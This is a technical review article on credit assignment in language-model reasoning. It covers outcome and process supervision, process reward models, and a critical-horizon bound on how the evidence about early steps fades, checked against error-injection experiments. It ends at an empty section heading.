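# Process Supervision and Step Verification for Credit Assignment in Long Reasoning Chains

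## Credit assignment, and feedback on outcomes or on steps

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step in a long process contributed to its final success or failure. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a semiconductor wafer that fails its final test after a hundred fabrication steps, any of which could have caused the defect. Training large language models poses the same problem, because they answer hard questions by writing out many steps of reasoning and the training procedure often checks only the final answer. The main proposed remedy is process supervision, or feedback on the intermediate steps.

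### How a model learns from its own reasoning

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. When it works through a problem before answering, the steps it writes from the question to the final answer form a reasoning chain. Steps have no natural boundary, and researchers often count each line as one. A prefix is the question together with all the steps written so far. The model writes each new step based on the prefix, much as a chess player chooses a move based on the position on the board. Two prefixes can have the same content in different words ("the school has 144 pencils", "that makes 144 pencils in all"), and Emadi argues that credit should attach to the content.

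Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several chains for the same question, a program scores them, and training updates the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring chains more probable and those of low-scoring chains less probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which wrote 16 chains for each question. One reward came from a rule that compared each final answer with the correct one, and another covered the layout of the response, but neither depended on the quality of the reasoning.

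The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then scores each chain relative to the others by subtracting the group's average reward from the chain's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 12 of the 16 chains end in the right answer and earn 1, while the other four earn 0 (ignoring the layout reward). The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every right chain scores about +0.58 and every wrong one about −1.73. During training, DeepSeek's chains grew steadily longer, though length was not part of the reward.

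### One wrong step in five

Take a small problem. A school buys 6 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each. It gives 15 pencils to each of 8 classes and shares the rest equally between 2 offices. How many pencils does each office get? The correct answer is 12. A model writes:

1. The school has 6 × 24 = 144 pencils.
2. The classes take 8 × 15 = 110 pencils.
3. That leaves 144 − 110 = 34 pencils.
4. Half of 34 is 17.
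5. Each office gets 17 pencils.

The product in step 2 should be 120. Everything after it is sound arithmetic on a wrong number.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. In this example, the feedback is a single "wrong", and GRPO gives all five steps the same advantage of −1.73, including the correct first step. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes this as discarding fine-grained credit assignment and treating all tokens equally.

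Feedback on outcomes can separate good steps from bad ones, but only statistically and with enough attempts. The correct line "6 × 24 = 144" appears in chains that end in right answers and in chains that end in wrong ones, so the updates that raise and lower its probability largely cancel. The incorrect line "8 × 15 = 110" appears mostly in chains that end in wrong answers, so the updates gradually make it less likely.

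Process supervision is feedback on intermediate steps, with or without feedback on the answer. It needs a checker (a person, model or program) that judges a step or a prefix directly. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), human annotators marked the first step in each solution that contained a major mistake. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. For the pencil problem, this gives one "correct" followed by four "incorrect", so a single chain is enough to locate the first major mistake.

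People are slow and expensive checkers, so researchers use a limited set of labels to train a process reward model, a model that scores the steps of a reasoning chain. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions for this purpose. (An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns from final results alone.)

Marking only the first error avoids ambiguity about whether later steps are correct. In step 3 of the pencil chain, the subtraction 144 − 110 = 34 is correct, but the statement that 34 pencils remain is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by labelling prefixes instead of isolated steps, because later steps inherit earlier errors. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels can switch from "correct" to "incorrect" but never back. Lightman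 and colleagues also stopped at the first incorrect step, partly to limit the cost of labelling. They point out that with this scheme, outcome and process supervision both indicate that every step of a correct solution is correct, while for an incorrect solution process supervision also gives the location of the mistake.

### Right answers from wrong steps

That equivalence holds only if a right answer implies right steps, but wrong steps can also lead to a right answer. For example, the model might write 8 × 15 = 110 in step 2 and 144 − 110 = 24 in step 3. The two errors cancel, and the model still gets the right answer of 12 pencils per office. Outcome supervision rewards this chain in full, so training makes both errors more likely. If the model instead notices the wrong product in step 3, corrects it to 120 and reaches the right answer, outcome supervision rewards both the error and the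 correction.

In a real example from Uesato and colleagues, a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days if they change masks twice on every outing and go out three times a day. The model correctly answered 12, but its working included the statement that there are two days in a day.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, describes two ways a model can reach such results. The model may ignore the text and rely on something memorised that happens to agree with the expected answer, or it may go wrong and later correct itself, leaving the bad steps in the chain. Of the chains in *GRACE* with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three leading models solve 79 hard physics questions and looked for the first false step in each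 of the 237 solutions. They found one in 107 solutions, 24 of which (22%) had the right final answer. Neither figure is a general rate, because the tasks and the definitions of a bad step differ, but both are too high for a right answer to prove that the steps are sound.

### Validity and contribution to success

Whether a step is valid is a different question from whether it changed the chance of success, and much of the literature on step feedback depends on which question a method addresses.

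A step's validity depends on the step and what comes before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. A competent reader can judge this without knowing how the chain ends.

A step's contribution depends on what happens after it, and reinforcement learning has exact terms for this. The value of a prefix is the probability that the current model reaches a correct answer from there. One can estimate it by having the model finish the problem from that prefix several times. Each completion is a rollout. If 8 of 10 rollouts from the end of step 1 give the right answer, the estimated value is 0.8. Training a critic, a network that predicts the value from the prefix, takes less compute but is less direct.

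The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings:

advantage of step *t* = value after step *t* − value before step *t*

The value before the step averages over everything the model might have written next, so the advantage measures how much better or worse the chosen step is than the model's average step at that point. Training raises the probability of steps with a positive advantage and lowers that of steps with a negative one.

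Here is the original pencil chain with invented but plausible values, starting from a value of 0.80 for the question alone.

| Step | Outcome feedback | Step label | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 24 = 144 | none | correct | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2. 8 × 15 = 110 | none | incorrect | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 3. 144 − 110 = 34 | none | incorrect | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4. Half of 34 is 17 | none | incorrect | 0.02 | −0.03 |
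| 5. Answer: 17 | wrong | incorrect | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The value after step 2 is not zero, because the model sometimes corrects its own mistake. The advantages add up to −0.80, which is the final result (0) minus the value of the question alone (0.80). The sum always equals this difference, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The advantages thus divide the total drop among the steps, and seven-eighths of it is assigned to step 2.

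In this chain, the label and the advantage identify the same faulty step, but they can also disagree. Suppose the model begins by writing that there are 6 boxes and that each holds 24 pencils. This step is correct because it restates the question, but the value stays at 0.80, so the advantage is zero. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use this kind of restatement in *Rewarding Progress* as their example of a step that makes no progress. Lightman and colleagues found that some of their solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that barely advanced the problem. They therefore told labellers to reserve "positive" for correct steps that also move towards the solution and to mark correct steps without progress as "neutral".

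Suppose that after step 1 the model remarks that 144 pencils make ten dozen, when they make twelve. If nothing later depends on the remark, the value hardly changes and the chain ends in the right answer. A validity checker should still flag the error, and under the first-error convention every later prefix also counts as incorrect. A measure of contribution would give it little weight. Setlur and colleagues go further, arguing that a model may have to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer, so rewards for correctness alone could discourage useful exploration. Emadi's framework includes a class of tasks in which success requires every step to be valid. The examples with the ten-dozen remark and the two slips that cancelled fall outside that class.

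A step's contribution, unlike its correctness, also depends on which model finishes the chain. A stronger model might notice nearly every time that the product in step 2 is wrong (8 × 15 is 120), so the value under that model would drop only from 0.98 to 0.95. Setlur and colleagues note that when a solver can succeed from any step, advantages cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones because they are all close to zero.

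*Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that sentences that set out a plan or backtrack from an approach are more important than those that recall a fact or carry out a computation. It measures a sentence's importance by resampling the chain from that point and comparing the final answers.

Human labels often mix the two questions of whether a step is valid and whether the solution can still succeed from there. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the correct solution was out of reach until someone undid the step. Yeadon and colleagues identified only the first false step, because finding the step most responsible for the answer would have required a second judgement about cause and effect, which they considered less reliable.

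The term "process reward model" has the same ambiguity, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They use it for a model that scores whether steps are correct. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the score is the probability of a correct final answer given the prefix, which is a value. A score of 0.1 on step 2 could therefore mean that the step is probably wrong or that the final answer will probably be wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) want to reserve the name for models that judge whether steps are correct and call the others value models. Their reason is that rollouts are a noisy guide to a step's validity, since a model can reach a right answer after a wrong step or a wrong answer after a right one.

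### Why length makes credit harder

A mistake in a five-step chain can be in only a few places, but real chains are much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that browse the web or repair software can use hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task. When the only feedback is a single verdict at the end, a mistake near the start receives the same blame as the dozens of sound actions after it.

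A longer chain has more steps that could be at fault, and it also makes each early step harder to judge from the result, because later steps can ruin a good beginning or repair a bad one. In the pencil chain, the values before and after the error are 0.80 and 0.10, so a handful of rollouts from each prefix would show the difference. But if hundreds of steps followed, and the model succeeded 31% of the time after a good early step and 30% after a bad one, it would take about 17,000 rollouts from each prefix for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. In Emadi's theory, the signal shrinks exponentially with the number of remaining steps, and beyond a "critical horizon" a step can't be judged from outcomes alone with a realistic number of samples.

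*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents and found throughout that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by producing signals for individual steps. A checker that reads step 2 of the pencil problem can flag 8 × 15 = 110 as an error immediately, however many steps follow. But the checker may be wrong, and it only assesses whether a step is valid, whereas training requires knowing which steps change the chance of success. Whether step feedback makes it possible to judge the early part of a long chain reliably depends on how fast the evidence from outcomes fades and how good the checkers are.

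## How the signal about an early step fades: the critical horizon

The evidence about a step fades at a rate that depends on how later steps alter it. Emadi derives the exponential decay by treating those later steps as a noisy channel, like a line of people who pass on a message and sometimes mishear it. This gives an upper limit on how much information about an early step can reach the final answer. The proof is short, but it is harder to determine whether its assumptions fit a language model.

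### Two hypotheses about one step

The argument is based on the abstract state of a chain, which is what the chain has established so far, regardless of wording. In the pencil problem, the state after step 1 might be "144 pencils bought, nothing handed out yet". A chain of *H* steps passes through a series of these states, and the last state alone determines whether the answer is right.

The proof requires these states to be lumpable, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Two prefixes that count as the same state must therefore have the same probability of leading to each next state, whatever their wording. This makes the sequence of states a Markov chain.

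Suppose two hypotheses differ only in whether step *t* is sound or flawed. Everything before step *t* happens in the same way under both. Later steps may repair an error or build on it, but they follow the same rules from any given state under both hypotheses. An observer sees only the verdicts ("right" or "wrong") on *n* independent chains, all produced under one hypothesis, and has to decide which one it was. A training procedure also has the text of every chain.

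Suppose every state is either "on track" or "off track". If a sound step *t* leaves the chain on track 66% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time, how many verdicts does the observer need to tell which kind of step it was?

### What survives a single step

Emadi measures the difference between the two hypotheses by the chi-squared divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same states, it is

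χ²(*P*‖*Q*) = sum over all states of (*P* − *Q*)² / *Q*

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In the example, *P* is 66%/34% and *Q* is 50%/50%, so the divergence is 0.16²/0.5 + 0.16²/0.5, or about 0.10. Emadi writes Δ² for this initial divergence, just after step *t*.

If the chain then takes another step and switches between "on track" and "off track" with probability *p* = 0.1, the 66% becomes 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 62.8%, and the 50% stays at 50%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 12.8, or to 1 − 2*p* = 0.8 of its previous size. The divergence depends on the square of the gap, so it shrinks to (1 − 2*p*)² = 0.64 of its previous size.

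The contraction coefficient η is the largest fraction of the divergence that can survive a step, over all pairs of starting distributions. For the two-state chain, η = (1 − 2*p*)². This is 1 if the chain never switches and 0 if it switches half the time, since the next state is then independent of the current one. An uneven starting *Q* can only increase the loss. With two states, the divergence is the squared gap divided by *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share on track under *Q*. Switching pulls *q* towards one half, which increases the denominator.

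Processing data cannot create information about its source. A "strong data-processing inequality" also gives the fraction of that information that must be lost. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) survey these inequalities in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* and list nine applications, including circuits built from unreliable components and the behaviour of magnets at high temperature. All nine use the inequality to prove that something is impossible, and Emadi's theorem is the same kind of result.

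With more than two states, η depends on how much the possible futures of different states overlap. If two states can lead to the same next state, observing that next state leaves some doubt about where the chain came from. Emadi illustrates this with an invented reasoning model that has three states:

| Current state | Next: on track | Next: minor error | Next: fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
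| Minor error | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fatal error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Every entry is at least 0.1. One can therefore think of each step as a lottery that, with probability 0.3, picks the next state without regard to the current one. It follows that η is at most 0.7. Another of Emadi's bounds compares the rows pair by pair. The rows that overlap least are the top and bottom ones, which share 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 of their probability, so η is in fact at most 0.6. (Emadi calls this bound the looser of the two, but it can never be looser, since any two rows share at least the smallest entry in every column.)

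For a finite set of states, η falls below 1 only if every pair of states shares a possible next state. If even one pair does not, η stays at 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any decay. In the table, a chain with a "fatal" error has a 30% chance of improving at every step, so the possible next states always overlap. Whether errors in real reasoning are this easy to repair is an empirical question.

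### From one step to the critical horizon

If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the divergence, then *H* − *t* steps preserve at most η^(*H* − *t*). The verdict depends only on the final state, and reducing that state to "right" or "wrong" cannot add information. The divergence between the verdicts under the two hypotheses is therefore at most

η^(*H* − *t*) · Δ²

In the two-state chain with *p* = 0.1, the 16-point gap falls to 1.7 points after 10 steps and to 0.18 points after 20.

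The next part of the proof converts this divergence into a number of verdicts. If one verdict carries a small divergence δ, then *n* independent verdicts together carry (1 + δ)^*n* − 1, which is close to *n*δ as long as *n*δ is small. Evidence thus accumulates roughly in proportion to *n*. Emadi measures the observer's error, ε, by adding the probabilities of the two possible mistakes (calling a sound step flawed, and calling a flawed step sound). A blind guess has a total error of 1 and a perfect test 0. The best possible total error is 1 minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any set of results. That distance is at most the square root of *n*δ in the range that matters here, so an error of ε or less requires *n*δ to be at least (1 − ε)². Substituting the limit on δ gives

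*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(*H* − *t*) · Δ²)

The required number of outcomes is thus multiplied by at least 1/η for every additional step between step *t* and the answer. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon:

*H* − *t* ≤ ln(*n*Δ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η)

For a fixed error target this is roughly ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η).

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, roughly the difference between being on track 66% and 50% of the time, the horizon for η = 0.9 is ln(100,000) / ln(1/0.9), or about 109 steps (Emadi rounds it to 110). For η = 0.7, it is about 32 steps. In the two-state chain, these values of η correspond to switching probabilities of only 2.6% and 8.2% per step.

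The next table shows the minimum number of outcomes at several distances, for the same Δ² and a total error of 0.1.

| Steps between step *t* and the answer | Minimum outcomes, η = 0.9 | Minimum outcomes, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 290 |
| 30 | 190 | 360,000 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 450 million |
| 100 | 305,000 | 25 quadrillion |

More data extends the horizon very little, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of *n*, the number of outcomes. Doubling *n* adds 6.6 steps at η = 0.9 and 1.9 steps at η = 0.7. In the introduction, Emadi describes steps beyond the horizon as impossible to evaluate "regardless of sample size, algorithm, or computational budget". That is too strong, since the horizon is defined for a particular sample size. A million times as many outcomes would extend it by 131 steps at η = 0.9, though collecting them would be far too expensive in most settings.

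### Why a step inside the horizon may still be out of reach

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the surviving signal, so there may be no signal even where the bound is high. Being within the horizon is therefore necessary for judging a step from outcomes, but not sufficient. Emadi states the formal result this way, but claims in the worked example that a million outcomes "can reliably evaluate" any step up to 110 steps from the end, and in a remark on the theorem that a handful of outcomes is enough whenever η^(*H* − *t*) · Δ² exceeds 1. Neither claim follows from an upper bound.

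The harmless remark that 144 pencils make ten dozen is a counterexample. If the abstract state records what the chain has claimed, a chain with this error is in a different state from one that correctly says "twelve dozen", and Δ² can be arbitrarily large. But both chains are equally likely to end in the right answer, so no number of verdicts on that answer can reveal the error, even if it comes two steps from the end.

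Even for a step that does affect the answer, the minimum understates how many outcomes are needed. For the early step that raises the success rate only from 30% to 31%, the divergence between the verdicts is about 0.0005, and the formula requires at least 1,700 outcomes for a total error of 0.1. The best possible test, given both percentages in advance, needs about 23,000. Needing over 13 times as many outcomes shortens the usable horizon by about 25 steps at η = 0.9, even when the signal fades as slowly as the theorem permits.

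Such chains exist, so no proof could replace the exponential with something milder for all of them. In the two-state chain, the divergence from an even split shrinks by exactly the fraction 1 − η at every step. Emadi makes the same point with a two-state example but compares against a very uneven split, for which the divergence initially falls faster than the paper states. The exponential rate still holds after this correction.

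### How appended text can lose information

A language model only adds to the prefix, so the finished chain still contains step 2 exactly as it was written. It seems odd that such a process could lose information about its early steps.

According to Emadi, the loss happens among the abstract states. Two different texts can arrive at the same content, and from then on the content no longer shows which route the chain took. Suppose one chain computes 8 × 15 = 120 correctly, while another writes 110 and then corrects it to 120. Both have now established that 24 pencils remain. If the rest of the solution depends only on that fact, the two chains have the same chance of success, and their verdicts cannot show which of them contained the error.

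Information about whether a step was good disappears only when chains in different states go on to reach the same state, for example when one repairs an error or both make the same later mistake. The paper attributes this loss to the merging of many wordings into one meaning, but merging alone does not produce it. Treating "therefore *t* = 5" and "thus we conclude *t* equals 5" as the same state discards only a difference in phrasing. If every state led to its own separate successor, η would be 1 however many wordings each state covered.

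The states should therefore be neither too detailed nor too coarse. Emadi describes lumpability as a modelling choice that one can always satisfy by making the states more detailed. In the extreme case, the state is the entire text. Two different texts stay different as they grow, so their possible future states never overlap, η is 1 and the theorem no longer implies that the signal fades. Coarser states bring η below 1 but may break the assumption that wording and history have no further effect. For example, a model that has just corrected a slip might check its next calculation more carefully than a model that made no slip, even though both have established the same facts.

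Emadi allows for small departures from the idealised next-state probabilities. If the true probabilities differ from these by at most δ at each step (in total variation distance), the upper bound on the difference between the verdicts rises by 2(*H* − *t*)δ. In the paper's example, with 50 steps and a discrepancy of 0.001 per step, the bound rises by 0.1. Emadi considers such increases typically negligible.

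However, 0.1 is far larger than the signal that the theorem bounds. At η = 0.7 and Δ² = 0.1, the idealised difference between the verdicts after 50 steps is at most 0.00003. Emadi's result shows that at least about 450 million outcomes are then needed for an error of at most 0.1 under either hypothesis. Adding the penalty reduces this lower bound to 8. Eight outcomes would hardly be enough in practice, and the discrepancies might carry no information about step *t*. But a deviation of one part in a thousand per step is enough to remove the guarantee that the task is infeasible, so for a long chain the theorem gives only a weak bound for any process that merely resembles the idealised one.

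### Sampling temperature

Emadi connects η to the sampling temperature, which developers control directly. A language model scores each candidate for its next token, and the temperature determines how strongly the choice favours high scores. A higher temperature flattens the probability distribution, making less likely tokens more probable and the output more diverse (*Let it Calm*, 2025).

According to Emadi, more diverse continuations make it harder to trace an outcome back to an early step, because chains from different states are more likely to end up in the same places. The paper proves this for two extremes. η is 0 if the next state no longer depends on the current one at very high temperature, and 1 if each state leads to exactly one successor at very low temperature and no two states share a successor. Between these extremes, a higher temperature can raise the smallest transition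 probability, and when it does, the limit on η tightens.

Each of these statements depends on a condition that a language model may not meet. Sampling at an extremely high temperature produces gibberish, but the sentence "the school has 144 pencils" remains in the text before it, so the state need not become independent of the past. At very low temperature, a model might reliably notice and fix a wrong product. The states with the right and wrong products would then lead to the same next state, and the signal about the error would vanish in a single step even without randomness. Emadi does not measure how η changes with temperature in any model, so the claim that temperature controls the horizon remains a plausible conjecture for ordinary settings.

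Lowering the temperature would also have a drawback, since it would reduce exploration. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025), a study of training on automatically checked answers, argues that higher temperatures during training expose the model to diverse reasoning paths, which supply useful learning signals even when some of them lead to wrong answers. Training setups often use higher temperatures for this reason. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, used a temperature of 1.0 to generate eight attempts per problem during training and 0.6 for evaluation. Emadi accepts the need for exploration and concludes that developers who want it should add feedback at intermediate points. Temperature also affects how similar repeated attempts are, and therefore how much extra sampling can help.

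### Tests on artificial chains

Emadi tested the decay and the horizon on simulated Markov chains with ten states and up to 40 steps. At each step, the chain kept its current state with probability √η and otherwise drew its next state at random from all ten. Under one hypothesis the chain was certain to be in a particular state after step *t*, and under the other it was equally likely to be in any of the ten, which gives Δ² = 9.

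For η = 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the divergence fell exactly along the predicted exponential curves. Each step of such a chain multiplies every departure from an even distribution by √η, and the divergence depends on the squares of those departures, so each step multiplies it by η. Because this match follows from the mathematics of the chain, it confirms the algebra and the code.

A second simulation measured how accurately a classifier could distinguish the two hypotheses, using 1,000 samples of each. At η = 0.7, accuracy fell from 89% at a distance of one step to the chance level of 50% at around 23 steps. The predicted horizon was about 26 steps. At η = 0.8, the predicted horizon was 41 steps, longer than the chain, and accuracy declined steadily but stayed above chance. Emadi describes the formula as a tight upper bound and attributes the gap between 23 and 26 to using a simple classifier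 instead of the best possible test.

The classifier's weakness matters more than that small gap suggests. One step from the end, the chain is still in its original state about 85% of the time under one hypothesis and 10% under the other. A single observation of the final state would identify the right hypothesis about 88% of the time, and 1,000 observations would make a mistake practically impossible. The classifier's 89% accuracy therefore shows that it made little use of the sample size. At 23 steps, where it was down to chance, a good test that counted how often the chain ended in its original state would still be right about 78% of the time, and at 26 steps about 68%. Accuracy in these chains declines gradually, with no sharp transition at the horizon, and the near match between 23 and 26 is weak evidence for the formula.

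Emadi defines η as the worst case over all pairs of distributions and gives it as exactly 0.7 for the test chain, but that figure holds when one of the two distributions is uniform, as it was in the simulation. *Non-linear Log-Sobolev inequalities for the Potts semigroup and applications to reconstruction problems* (2020) derives the worst case for chains of this type. With *k* states and a weight λ on keeping the current one, it is *k*λ² / ((*k* − 2)λ + 2), or about 0.81 for ten states and λ = √0.7. The worst-case coefficient would have given a predicted horizon of about 42 steps, well beyond the point where the classifier failed. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only an upper limit, but that limit can be loose.

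Neither simulation used a language model. Emadi also ran experiments on a model's solutions to grade-school math problems, but these examined the similarity of repeated attempts and the scoring of steps. The paper proposes ways to estimate η for a real model, such as sampling continuations from different prefixes and measuring their overlap, but reports no estimate. The η values of 0.7 and 0.9 in the worked examples, and the resulting horizons of 32 and 109 steps, are therefore only illustrative.

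## Whether errors in reasoning persist or get repaired

If later steps repair an error, it has little effect on the final answer, but if errors persist, chains that began well still differ at the end from chains that began badly. Emadi's horizon formula covers both cases, but the horizons it gives for them can differ by a factor of more than thirty, and outcomes stop being useful for a different reason in each case.

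### Healing chains and brittle chains

Emadi's three-state example is a healing chain, with a 10% chance of being back on track one step after a "fatal error". Emadi's limit of 0.7 on η gives a horizon of 32 steps for a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1.

In a brittle chain, one error spoils everything after it. A sound chain breaks with probability *p* at each step, and a broken one never recovers. Suppose that a share *a* of chains is sound under one hypothesis and a share *b* under the other. One more step multiplies both shares by 1 − *p*, and the fraction of the chi-squared divergence that survives is

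(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) / (1 − (1 − *p*)*b*)

This fraction is always below 1 − *p* and approaches it as *b* falls towards zero, so η = 1 − *p*. With the same million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 1,145 steps at *p* = 0.01 and 224 steps at *p* = 0.05.

The next table gives the chance of a correct answer in both kinds of chain, with *p* = 0.01 for the brittle chain. The healing chain's answer counts as correct if the chain ends on track.

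| Steps left | Healing, now on track | Healing, now in fatal error | Brittle, now sound | Brittle, now broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.4% | 26.8% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 90.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 36.6% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.004% | 0% |

In the healing chain, right answers stay common at any length, but after ten steps they hardly depend on whether the chain began with a fatal error. In the brittle chain, a right answer always means that the early steps were sound, but right answers become rare when many steps remain. With 1,000 steps left, a sound chain succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If 66% of chains are sound under one hypothesis and 50% under the other, a million attempts produce about 28 successes under the first and 22 under the second, and either count varies by about five by chance. At the horizon, a sound chain succeeds once in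 100,000 attempts, so the formula marks roughly the point where successes run out.

Emadi's paper mixes chains whose errors persist with chains whose errors get repaired. In tasks where success requires every step to be valid, the abstract state must record whether any earlier step was wrong, because one wrong step means failure, and no later step can erase that record. Such a chain is brittle, yet Emadi illustrates decay with a reasoning model whose errors get repaired. Elsewhere the paper considers a brittle chain of 100 steps, each 99% reliable (*p* = 0.01), which succeeds 37% of the time. All of its steps lie well inside the horizon of 1,145.

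### How much credit is left to assign

In a healing chain, the decay that makes an early step hard to detect from the result also means that the step has little effect on the result. With only two possible verdicts, the gap in success rates is at most half the square root of η^(*H* − *t*) · Δ². For η = 0.7, Δ² = 0.1 and a distance of 32 steps, that is 0.05 percentage points. The limits for more distant steps form a decreasing geometric series, so all the steps beyond the horizon together could change the success rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

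A training procedure that ignores those early steps loses almost nothing, as long as the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. But values and advantages are always defined relative to the current model. If the model learns to preserve a good beginning instead of repeatedly making and repairing errors, η rises and the early steps start to matter. The validity of an early step can also matter for its own sake, because someone reading a proof needs a faulty line corrected even if the conclusion is true.

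In a brittle chain, reducing the per-step error rate *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the success rate over 1,000 steps from one in 23,000 to 37%. Feedback on early steps would be very valuable in such a chain, while training on outcomes alone would almost never have a success to learn from at the higher error rate. The case for step feedback therefore depends heavily on whether language models produce brittle chains.

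### Planted errors

Researchers can plant an error in a chain and let the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open reasoning models, using problems that all nine models had solved (600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic). They cut each chain at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, altered the text before the cut, and had the same model finish the problem eight times. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

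In most cases, at least five of the eight completions still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Early alterations did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) recovered least often. Two 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. The share jumped after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Repairing a single wrong step lengthened the chain by 9% to 32% for eight models and by about 390% for another.

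Recovery from an error depended mainly on the model that finished the chain. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the beginning and QwQ-32B took over after the alteration, the pair still solved 97% of problems by the five-of-eight standard. With the roles reversed, they solved 67%.

Several features of this experiment make recovery look easier than it may be in practice. It used only problems the models could solve. A different language model wrote the wrong steps, and the change in style may have alerted the models to them, since even a correct step from the other model could prompt a "wait". The paper's example of a wrong step correctly restates the problem, so some of the planted errors may not have been errors.

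Paraphrasing the chain so far caused the most consistent loss of accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, even though it preserved the meaning. The paraphrases removed most of the expressions of doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, and most of them wrote much shorter chains. This is direct evidence against the condition in Emadi's theorem that prefixes with the same content have the same future, at least if "content" means only the mathematical claims. A workable abstract state would also have to include how cautiously the model is reasoning.

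Recovery is less reliable on harder problems. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 53 competition questions with a faulty opening written by a 7-billion-parameter model. It includes only openings from which neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter one recovered. The openings average 1,355 tokens because a "step" in this work runs until the model writes "Alternatively" and can contain a whole first attempt.

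Accuracy typically fell by 3.7 to 11.4 points across the eight models tested when they continued from the bad openings instead of starting from the question alone, or about two to six fewer right answers out of 53. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 25 of the questions with no loss of accuracy from the bad openings. Most models kept much of their accuracy even though the openings were selected for being hard to recover from, but the loss was still visible after thousands of further tokens.

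Liao and colleagues also report much larger losses from what they call a minor perturbation of the first step. The "first step" in this test was the conclusion of a finished solution, with its explicit statement of the answer removed. The altered version replaced any remaining instances of the correct number with one that was off by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct first step and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The altered step gave the models a nearly complete argument for a wrong answer, which is closer to an error at the end of a chain than at the beginning.

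*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports another test, in which mistakes were planted in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B, a model without special training for long reasoning, on grade-school problems. A wrong number in the last of four steps reduced accuracy by 51.7 points, but a wrong number in step 2 reduced it by only 14.6. This appears to contradict the finding that early errors do more damage. The paper attributes the pattern to models becoming more committed to a line of reasoning as they approach the answer. A simpler explanation is that after an error in the last step, no steps remain in which to repair it. If a model repairs errors as it reasons, an error should do less damage the further it is from the answer.

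In the long chains that von Recum and colleagues studied, even the latest alteration left the model a tenth of its reasoning, which was often enough for a short repair. An earlier alteration left more room for repair but less correct work to return to. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) injected unhelpful text even earlier, at the very start of the reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models struggle to recover from a misleading start, but they object that the method resembles an attack on the prompt because it uses none of the model's own reasoning.

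### Continuing from a model's own mistakes

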